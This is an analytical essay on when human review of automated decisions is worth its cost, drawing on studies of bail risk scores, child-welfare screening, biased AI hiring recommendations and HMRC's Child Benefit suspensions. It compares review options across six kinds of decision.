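This could have happened even if each judge treated Black and white defendants alike. Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points on average after the law changed, but the increase was 3.8 points smaller where a judge's share of Black defendants was 10 points higher. Suppose one judge grants lenient bail to 60% of defendants and sees 900 white and 100 Black people, while another grants it to 30% and sees 500 of each. Together they grant it to 49% of the white defendants and 35% of the Black defendants, although neither considers race.

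Albright tentatively suggests that a lenient recommendation protects judges from criticism better in some counties than in others. The racial comparison is also less settled than the main finding that recommendations change judges' decisions. The results and conclusion in the April 2025 version of Albright's paper no longer cover race.

### The same discretion, two effects

Virginia's courts began using risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies in the early 2000s. A low score led to a recommendation against jail or prison, but judges followed it less than half the time. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that judges also kept about 16% of people whose scores were too high for the recommendation out of jail and prison. In this group, judges were roughly three percentage points less likely to do so for Black defendants than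 for white defendants with similar scores and the same sentencing guidelines. Among people with low scores, the racial difference was not statistically significant.

Judges can be selectively lenient in this way and still produce a smaller gap than the software would. Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable change in racial disparities across the state after courts adopted the scores, although they could not rule out a 12% relative increase in Black defendants' sentences. When they simulated judges always following the recommendations, Black defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 3.7 percentage points relative to white defendants', because Black defendants had higher scores on average. But that result weakened when the simulation gave some low-risk defendants short jail terms instead of none, so it is weak evidence that judges narrowed the gap.

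Among the half of judges who responded most to the scores, Black defendants' sentences grew about 17% longer relative to white defendants'. Stevenson and Doleac attribute this partly to the scores themselves and partly to judges' greater leniency towards high-scoring white defendants.

The effect on young people was much clearer. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so defendants under 23 tended to have high scores. If judges had always followed the recommendations, young people's chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older people's, but it rose by only four because judges were often lenient with young defendants. The abstract of the published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), also lists longer sentences for young people as a downside of strictly following the recommendations, but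 does not mention race.

Judges were probably lenient because they thought young people are less to blame for what they do, which is a long-standing reason for lighter sentences. Someone who thinks sentences should only prevent crime would count this leniency as a mistake. An agency therefore has to decide which differences between groups are legitimate before it can tell whether reviewers are correcting the software or undermining it.

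### Reviewers who keep to their own standards

Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provide the clearest case of reviewers narrowing a gap. When someone reports a concern about a child, a screener sees a risk score and decides whether the county should investigate. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compares the screeners' decisions between 2016 and 2018 with those of a hypothetical program that investigated every child it rated high-risk.

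| Share of reported children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Screeners with the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Screeners before the county had the score | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

Unlike in Kentucky, the gap narrows on both measures. Relying on the program alone would have led to investigations of Black children 1.36 times as often as white children, while screeners who had the score investigated Black children 1.16 times as often.

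The last row shows that screeners investigated almost the same share of each group after the score was introduced as before, so they may have narrowed the program's gap largely by deciding as they always had, rather than by carefully correcting it. Stapleton and colleagues are wary of this comparison over time, since other things may have changed too. If the comparison is right, the result depended on staff having a smaller gap than the program to begin with. In an office where staff were more biased than the program, the same independence would have widened the gap.

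A smaller gap also doesn't prove that decisions are better, because some children who go uninvestigated need help. The study first found that the program alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the screeners. After the county supplied corrected data, the screeners were two points more accurate. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not say which was more accurate overall. The correction barely changed the racial finding or the related finding that the program's accuracy differed by 13.6 points between Black and white children, while the screeners' differed by 5.8.

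### Passing on the software's bias

Reviewers with no strong standards of their own may adopt the software's. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen job applicants across 1,526 trials. In each trial, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Some trials included recommendations that appeared to come from AI, but the researchers had fixed them in advance. The moderately biased recommendations favoured white or non-white men about as strongly as real language models had in a separate test.

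Participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the recommendations favoured a group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. They did so even when the recommendations ran against common stereotypes, for example by favouring non-white candidates for well-paid jobs, so prejudice alone cannot explain the result. According to HR Dive, a trade publication, participants were as biased as the moderately biased recommendations and only slightly less biased than the severely biased ones.

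The experiment probably makes reviewers look somewhat worse than they are. The researchers had chosen candidates with similar qualifications, so participants lost little by following the advice. A recruiter might object if the software recommended a plainly weaker candidate. But bias is also hardest to notice when candidates are closely matched. Choosing Gary over Jamal looks reasonable in any one case, and a reviewer who sees one file at a time cannot compare the hundreds of choices that would reveal the pattern.

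In the European Commission's experiments, hiring and lending professionals followed an unfair system as readily as a fair one. If reviewers defer equally to both, the gap between groups depends on which system their employer buys.

In the résumé experiment, participants who first took an implicit association test were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. The test is a timed sorting exercise meant to reveal automatic associations, in this case between race and status. Wilson and colleagues did not study whether the effect would last through months of routine reviews.

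### Recruiters who can look beyond the list

Professional recruiters in Denmark did better. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025 at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, software recommended candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could review these candidates and then search for more, or use only their own search. Kaya and Bogers measured whether qualified men and women had similar chances of selection.

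The recruiters' own lists were fairer to both sexes than the software's. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the software's recommendations and then did their own search. However, recruiters chose when to use the software, often based on the industry or how hard the vacancy was to fill, so the vacancies with the fairest lists might have produced fairer lists anyway.

Jobindex also differs from the résumé experiment in ways that an agency could copy. It hides candidates' names, photographs and gender, so recruiters cannot easily favour men or women on purpose. Recruiters look at an average of about 106 CVs per vacancy and can find people the software left out. A reviewer who may only approve or reject the software's shortlist cannot add those people.

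Hiding names will not remove every preference. Kaya and Bogers describe another study in which software gave people lists with equal numbers of men and women. The balanced lists reduced gender bias in some occupations, but in others people's own preferences were strong enough to bring it back.

### Knowledge that corrects biased data

Reviewers who know why the software's data are misleading can adjust for it. Stevenson and Doleac point out that a criminal record may reflect where police patrol and whom prosecutors charge as much as what a person has done. Suppose two men have each used drugs ten times. Police caught one of them three times in a heavily patrolled neighbourhood and never caught the other. A program that counts convictions will rate the first man as a higher risk, but a judge who knows the neighbourhood could give those convictions less weight.

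The same local knowledge could lead another judge to treat everyone from that neighbourhood as dangerous. The weaker bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues, for example, gave more weight to demographic factors. An earlier version of that study reported that the 10% of judges who beat the software were both fairer and more accurate than it was. Skill at using extra facts may therefore help close gaps, but most of the judges lacked it.

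### Fewer errors and a wider gap

Reviewers can reduce the total number of errors while leaving one group worse off relative to another. In an invented example, software refuses 1,000 people in each of two groups, and 100 refusals in each group are wrong. Reviewers are more lenient with group A, so they overturn more of its wrong refusals and also more of its correct ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
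|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals before review | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong refusals that reviewers correct | 60 | 20 |
| Correct refusals that reviewers overturn | 27 | 9 |
| Wrong refusals after review | 40 | 80 |
| All errors after review | 67 | 89 |

Review cuts total errors from 200 to 156. Both groups have fewer wrongful denials than before, but group B now has twice as many as group A, although the software treated them equally.

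At the prices in the first break-even example, the review is just worth having, since it prevents a net $220,000 of losses and costs $200,000. That $20,000 gain combines a $65,000 gain for group A with a $45,000 loss for group B, because reviewers find so few of group B's errors. Someone who applied the formula to each group might stop reviewing group B's refusals, and the 20 people whose refusals the review corrects would then remain wrongly refused. The agency should first find out why its reviewers miss those errors, since the fault lies with the review, not the people in group B.

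An agency could easily miss this problem if it checked only the decisions that reviewers had changed. Of those changes, 60 of 87 were right in group A and 20 of 29 in group B, which is 69% in both groups. The difference appears only among the refusals that reviewers upheld, about 4% of which were wrong in group A and 8% in group B.

### Records an agency needs

To detect a gap like this, an agency has to save the software's original output, the final decision, the reviewer's identity and the reason for any change. Without the original output, nobody can tell whether the software or the reviewer produced the gap. The agency should also record which evidence the reviewer consulted, since reviewers may correct fewer errors in one group's cases simply because they seldom obtain the missing documents.

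The agency also needs to know which group each person belongs to. Many agencies don't record race, but they can estimate it statistically, as researchers did with tax returns, or ask people to volunteer it. They can store this information where auditors can see it but reviewers can't.

Independent investigators should then re-examine a random sample of upheld refusals from each group, as well as some that reviewers overturned. In the example, a sample of 100 upheld refusals per group would usually be too small to distinguish error rates of 4% and 8%, but 500 per group would probably be enough.

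The agency should compare results by reviewer and by office. If one reviewer treats group A more leniently than group B in similar cases, that reviewer may need training or closer supervision. If each reviewer treats both groups alike but the strictest reviewers work where most of group B lives, as may have happened in Kentucky, training them to ignore race would change little. The agency would instead need to bring its offices' standards closer together, or assign files to reviewers at random across the whole area.

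## Applying the test to six kinds of decision

Legislators usually have to choose a form of review for a whole class of decisions before anyone has measured the errors. For each of the six classes, the choice depends on weighing the benefit of review against the money and time it would take. The benefit depends on how large and reversible the loss is, how often the software is wrong, and whether a reviewer could learn information the software lacked. The answer may be review before the decision, review on request while the decision is on hold, sampled checks, or no review. The conclusions about bail, dismissals, and refusals of loans, tenancies and interviews are provisional because reliable error rates are missing.

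### Accusing someone of benefit fraud and stopping payment

A family that loses a benefit can fall behind on rent within weeks, and back payments do not undo all the harm. A fraud finding can add penalties that take years to pay off. MiDAS showed how often such findings can be wrong when no human reviews them. A recent British case shows that an official's approval may add little protection.

Between August and October 2025, HMRC, the UK's tax authority, stopped Child Benefit payments to 23,794 people because travel data suggested they had left the country. The data had known gaps, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). They covered only flights, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry appeared to be abroad. So did some people who had cancelled their trips. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told a parliamentary committee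 that about 23,700 of the cases had closed by late July 2026. In about 14,400 of those cases, or 61%, the person was eligible.

The true share could be higher or lower. HMRC ends payments to people who do not reply, so some of the 9,300 it classed as ineligible may have qualified. It also let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so it may have cleared some who did not qualify.

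HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff, not software, made each decision to suspend payment, but those staff decided without checking payroll records for signs that the person still worked in the UK. Experienced officials had made that check in a smaller trial in 2024. HMRC dropped it from the larger exercise because it had to use temporary staff, whom it thought too inexperienced to do it. HMRC later brought back a simpler version of the check and restored 5,327 payments as a result.

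Since March 2026, HMRC has given people a month to prove that they qualify before it stops their payments. The extra month costs little. Child Benefit is £27.05 a week for a first child, so paying the 9,300 ineligible people for four more weeks would have cost about £1 million if each had one child, or about £70 for each eligible person whose payments would have continued. HMRC estimates that the exercise saved £60 million.

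Someone weighing benefit against cost should therefore favour review before the decision, with payments continuing while the person responds. Measured errors support this conclusion for MiDAS and the travel data. Other programmes should have the same review until they measure their error rates, because without those rates the benefit of review can't be ruled out. Supporters of a right to a human decision would choose the same guarantee, as long as the official considered the person's response.

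Supporters of system checks would improve the data first. HMRC has restored the payroll check and added ferry and rail records. Marks reports that almost half of the first 650 people whose cases closed under the new process were ineligible, up from 39%. That share may rise further, because eligible people's cases closed sooner in the first exercise. But if roughly half of the people HMRC contacts are eligible, it still needs to hear from people before it stops paying them.

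### Refusing medical coverage

A patient who goes without treatment may suffer permanent harm. The best estimate of the error rate comes from the inspector general of the US health department, whose staff took a random sample of refusals that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers made in 2019. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2022) reports that 13% of the refused requests to approve treatment met Medicare's coverage rules, as did 18% of the refused claims for treatment already given.

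The sample included 250 refusals of each kind (American Physical Therapy Association [APTA], 2022). A sample of that size puts the error rate for treatment between about 9% and 17%, above the 7.7% break-even rate in the first example. But the 13% figure includes errors from both manual and computerised review, so it is not the software's own error rate.

Some kinds of care may have higher error rates. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a June 2026 report by the same inspector general (HHS OIG), examined requests for admission to nursing facilities. Insurers refused 12% of the requests, and patients or their providers appealed 18% of the refusals and won 95% of those appeals, according to PALTmed (2026), an association of clinicians who work in such facilities. Insurers therefore reversed about 17% of all refusals. According to AHA,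 one contractor, naviHealth, handled half of the requests and refused 14% of them, while insurers refused 11% of the requests they decided themselves.

A clinician can telephone the patient's doctor for information missing from the file. The delay need not be long. KFF found that large insurers' median response time for non-urgent requests in 2025 was about one day, and the software can approve other requests at once. The balance favours review before the decision by a clinician whose employer does not profit from refusals, unlike the companies in Medicare's WISeR pilot. This conclusion depends partly on an unknown error rate, because nobody has separated the software's mistakes from the staff's or measured how many mistakes clinicians catch.

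Refusals to pay for past treatment were wrong more often, but review on request is probably enough for them. The patient has already had the care, and the provider usually has billing staff who can object. The provider should not be able to bill the patient until someone has reviewed the refusal.

A right to a human decision would also require the clinician to hear from the patient. Supporters of system checks might instead propose removing the need for a decision. Some insurers already do this by exempting doctors whose requests they almost always approve, which avoids both the review and the wait.

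### Detaining someone before trial

A week in jail can't be undone, and a detained person may also lose a job or a home. The error rate is unknown because nobody sees what detained people would have done if released. A judge can learn facts at a hearing that the software lacks, but the evidence on whether judges use them well is mixed.

The price of the hearing has little effect on the break-even error rate, which depends much more on how often the judge releases people whom the software was right to detain. Suppose that a hearing costs $100, that a wrongful detention and a wrongful release each cost $50,000, and that the judge corrects half of the software's wrongful detentions. If the judge also releases 2% of the people who were rightly detained, the break-even error rate is about 4%. If the judge releases 20% of them, it is about 29%.

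Without those figures, the choice depends on how much worse it is to jail someone needlessly than to release someone who commits a crime. Many people would think needless jailing bad enough to require a judge to approve every detention in advance, but this conclusion depends more on a missing error rate than any other conclusion here does. Reviewing detentions only on request, with the decision on hold until the review, would not work because the defendant would go free in the meantime, and whether that is safe is what is in dispute.

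Supporters of a right to a human decision would require a judge to decide, regardless of the figures. Supporters of system checks might let software release low-risk people without waiting for a hearing, since courts can observe how released people behave. They would also measure each judge's results and give judges who did worse than the software less freedom to overrule it.

### Dismissing a worker or closing a platform account

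Reinstatement and back pay can make up for much of the loss from a wrongful dismissal, but they can't undo the debts or evictions it causes. No error rate is available. The Dutch data protection regulator established that no human took part in Uber's automatic deactivations, but it did not establish how many were mistaken. A reviewer can ask the driver or employee what happened and check whether a series of complaints came from the same customer.

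A driver who earns £600 a week and needs ten weeks to find similar work loses £6,000. If a £100 review corrects half of the mistakes, and false overrides are too rare to matter, the review pays for itself once about 3% of account closures are wrong. For a one-week suspension, the threshold is about 33%. Review before the decision is therefore reasonable for dismissals and permanent closures, and review on request for short suspensions. Both conclusions depend on the error rate, which is unknown. The employer has the records to measure it, so it should have to show that its mistakes are rare enough to do without a reviewer.

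If the right to a human decision covered every serious loss of income, it would include short suspensions of people who depend on each week's income. Supporters of system checks would accept human review of a sample of decisions, instead of review before each decision is made, once an outside auditor had found few mistakes.

### Refusing a loan, a tenancy or a job interview

One refusal usually does limited harm because the person can apply elsewhere, but that may not help if every company uses the same software. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, point out that different people make different mistakes, so one employer may hire someone another overlooked, while a popular program can overlook the same person every time. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse one good applicant in ten. If their errors are independent, only one good applicant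 in 100,000 is refused by all five, but if they all use the same program, one in ten is.

The error rate is unknown here too, because nobody sees how the people refused loans, tenancies or jobs would have done. A reviewer is unlikely to predict this better than the software, but can correct a false record, such as the background check that wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor.

Reviewing every refusal can take a long time. An employer that receives 200 applications and interviews ten people would need 19 hours to spend six minutes on each of the other 190. Review on request is better for loans and tenancies. A landlord who holds a £1,200-a-month flat for two days while someone checks a disputed record loses about £80 in rent. For interviews, sampled checks are probably enough if applicants can also correct wrong facts. These conclusions depend on error rates that are not available. A high rate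 of false records would justify reviewing tenancy applications before a decision is made, since losing a home does more harm than missing an interview.

Some supporters of a right to a human decision would have a person review every rejected application for credit or a job. Supporters of system checks would audit the software vendors, because correcting a program that many companies use helps applicants at all of those companies.

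### Granting a benefit or imposing a small penalty

An applicant loses nothing when software correctly approves a claim, and review before the decision would only delay the payment. However, the program that Wisconsin used to release held unemployment payments had projected weekly error rates of up to 26.8%. Ho and colleagues compare this with a federal quality measure under which 29% to 33% of ordinary unemployment decisions had faults, but that measure includes procedural faults such as poor explanations, so the comparison does not show that the program did better than staff.

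*The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) recommends a "human alongside the loop", where staff regularly check a random sample of the software's output. This guarantee suits grants. The paper also warns against an absolute right to opt out. If many people refused even to let software check their forms for blank entries, the agency would have to run two systems, and everyone might wait longer.

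People who receive small penalties need a way to object. A $100 review costs too much for a $150 fine, but if a driver sends a photograph showing that the car was not hers, a reviewer can settle the matter in five minutes. At $50 an hour, that costs about $4. If reviewers correct nine-tenths of the mistakes and cancel a negligible number of valid fines, these short reviews pay for themselves when about 3% of the disputed fines are wrong. The actual share is unknown, but a lower one would be surprising.

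People also have to be able to reach a reviewer. Ho and colleagues report that when researchers made 2,000 calls to government offices in 2021, fewer than 40% of those to unemployment agencies reached a live person. Supporters of a right to a human decision often exempt trivial matters, so they could accept this arrangement if callers could reach a person.

### The six decisions compared

The table separates decisions within a class where they need different guarantees.

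| Decision | Loss from a mistake | Guarantee | Does it rest on a missing error rate? | Rights view | System-checking view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit fraud finding or stopped payment | Large, partly reversible | Pre-decision review, with payments continuing | Not for MiDAS or the travel data; elsewhere yes | Same | Improve the data first, then review fewer cases |
| Refusal of treatment | Sometimes permanent | Pre-decision review by a clinician | Partly; the 13% mixes software and staff | Same, and hear the patient | Stop requiring approval where refusals are rare |
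| Refusal to pay for past treatment | Mostly money | Review on request, with no bill to the patient meanwhile | Partly | A human for large bills | Audit the insurer |
| Detention before trial | Very large, irreversible | Pre-decision review | Yes | Same at any error rate | Automatic release of low-risk people; measure judges |
| Dismissal or permanent account closure | Large, partly reversible | Pre-decision review | Yes | Same, and for some short suspensions | Sampled checks once mistakes are rare |
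| Refusal of a loan or tenancy | Moderate, but larger if repeated | Review on request, with the offer held briefly | Yes | A human for every refusal | Audit the vendor |
| Refusal of an interview | Usually small | Sampled checks and correction of wrong facts | Yes | A human for every refusal | Same |
| Grant of a benefit | None at first | Sampled checks | Partly; rates exist for few programmes | Same | Same |
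| Small penalty | Small, reversible | Review on request, with the penalty on hold | Slightly | Same | Sampled checks may be enough |

### Putting a decision on hold

An agency can put a decision on hold most easily when the person already has something to keep, such as a benefit, an account or the money for a fine. An applicant doesn't yet have what they applied for, so the nearest equivalent is to keep the flat or job open for a few days, or to treat a request as approved if the reviewer misses a deadline.

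If people lose nothing by requesting a hold, they have a reason to ask for review even when they know the decision is right. Powell feared this in *Mathews*. The best protection is a quick review, because someone who gains only a week by objecting has little reason to invent a dispute. The agency can also recover what it paid in the meantime, although it will recover little from people who have already spent the money on food.

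Some decisions are too urgent to wait for a reviewer. A platform that receives a credible report of an assault by a driver should suspend the account at once, have someone review the suspension within days, and pay the driver's lost earnings if the report was false.

### Reviewing only adverse decisions

Most of these guarantees cover only adverse decisions. This limit is often justified because it saves reviewers' time, spares successful applicants the wait, and focuses review on the decisions where the affected person has the most to lose. Wrongly denying a small benefit may leave a family unable to pay its rent, while wrongly granting one costs each taxpayer almost nothing.

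A wrongful grant can still add up to a large sum. The National Audit Office notes that after approving a claim for a newborn, HMRC may have no contact with the family until the child is 16. A parent who moves abroad when the child is two and keeps claiming for 14 years would receive about £19,700 at today's rates. HMRC may then try to recover the money, so payments that nobody reviewed can leave the parent with a large debt. Checking a sample of continuing payments would protect both the public and parents who misunderstood the rules.

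Reviewing only adverse decisions is much harder to defend when a mistaken favorable decision harms someone else. In child protection, an investigation is the adverse decision for the family, but wrongly leaving the family alone can hurt the child. Suppose software sorts 1,000 calls and recommends investigating 300 families. Of the 700 children in the other families, 14 are in danger. A reviewer who sees only the 300 cases may spare some parents an unnecessary visit but will never find those 14 children. Passengers may also be harmed if a platform's software approves a driver with a history of violence.

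For these decisions, the guarantee should cover any outcome that could do serious harm, whoever suffers it. In the example, staff could review all 300 proposed investigations, every call that alleges violence, and a random sample of the rest. Wrong grants also harm others when places are limited, because each person the software shortlists for an interview by mistake takes a place from someone else. That harm is smaller and more evenly spread, so reviewing a sample is more proportionate.

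### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan offer another way to choose which decisions need individual attention. They argue that a decider should not presume that a rule drawn from data suits a particular person, even if the rule is highly accurate. The decider must take enough care to rule out that this person is an exception. The care required increases with the possible harm, so a low-stakes decision may need only a cursory look.

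They judge the care by three criteria: how much of the person's own situation the rule takes into account (individualisation), how unsure the prediction remains (uncertainty), and what the person would suffer (harm). None of them requires proof of a mistake, which is useful in bail cases because a detained defendant can never prove that she would have come to court. A court that tossed a coin to decide whom to jail would violate the right even when it happened to decide correctly. A careful decision that turns out to be wrong can still respect the right.

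Uncertainty matters most for deciding whether to guarantee a reviewer. More information can remove some of it, but not the part that comes from chance or from choices the person has not yet made. Cen and Raghavan imagine officials deciding at birth whether to confine a child for life because it might one day commit murder. However much the officials knew about the baby, they could not be certain enough to justify confining it.

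A reviewer can help when the uncertainty is removable. One payslip could have cleared the woman in the MiDAS example, and one telephone call can supply a missing medical record. No reviewer can know for certain whether a defendant will commit a crime next month. In such a case the right supports a less harmful decision, such as release with conditions, rather than a second opinion from someone who cannot know either. By these criteria, benefit and medical refusals are better candidates for a guaranteed reviewer than the stakes alone might suggest, and bail is a weaker one.

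In the three-factor test, Powell judged procedures by how they work in most cases, so an agency can defend a procedure by showing that it usually works well. Under the right to be an exception, the agency has to show why the rule suits the particular person. This does not necessarily require a human reviewer, because a decision may have been made with enough care if the software flags uncertainty and requests a missing document.

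The proposal sets no scale for harm and no threshold for certainty, so two judges could apply it to the same loan and disagree. Its preference for the less harmful decision works poorly when leniency endangers someone else. Cen and Raghavan would let a decider answer a challenge by showing that more care would take significant resources or do disproportionate harm to others, which brings back much of the balancing. They also say that most data-driven rules cannot take in new kinds of information as a judge can, which was a fair description in 2022 but does not fit today's language models.

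### What changes as software improves

Better software weakens the balancing case for review, because reviewers have fewer mistakes to correct and more chances to overturn a correct decision. The table shows society's average gain or loss from one review, with the other figures unchanged from the first break-even example.

| Automated error rate | Wrongful denial costs $5,000 | Wrongful denial costs $50,000 | Wrongful denial costs $500,000 |
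|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $60 gain | $2,310 gain | $24,810 gain |
| 1% | $174 loss | $51 gain | $2,301 gain |
| 0.1% | $197 loss | $175 loss | $50 gain |

Very large losses can therefore justify reviewing the decisions of excellent software, but only if reviewers still find half of its mistakes, and the mistakes such software still makes may be the hardest to see. If reviewers caught only a tenth of them, even the review in the bottom right-hand corner would lose $150.

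Errors that fall on one group are another reason to keep reviewers, at least for that group, because a low average can hide them.

The Child Benefit exercise had such a group. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 people in Northern Ireland, Marks reports, and 744 (90%) were eligible, compared with about 60% elsewhere. Many people there fly home through the Republic of Ireland and cross the land border, so their return did not appear in the data. HMRC now leaves out people whose recorded journey was to the Republic. This spares eligible families an enquiry without using reviewers' time, but it will also miss some people who, like 82 of the 826, are not entitled to the money.

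The argument that people have a right to a human decision does not depend on the software's error rate, but the cost of correcting each mistake does. If each review costs $100 and reviewers catch half the mistakes, reviewing 1,000 refusals costs $100,000. When the software is wrong in 10% of refusals, those reviews correct 50 mistakes, at $2,000 each. When it is wrong in 0.1%, it takes 2,000 reviews on average to correct one mistake, at $200,000. Someone who counts only errors and costs would stop paying for reviews long before the error rate fell that low, but someone who thinks the state owes people a hearing would say that the $100,000 pays for 1,000 hearings at either rate.
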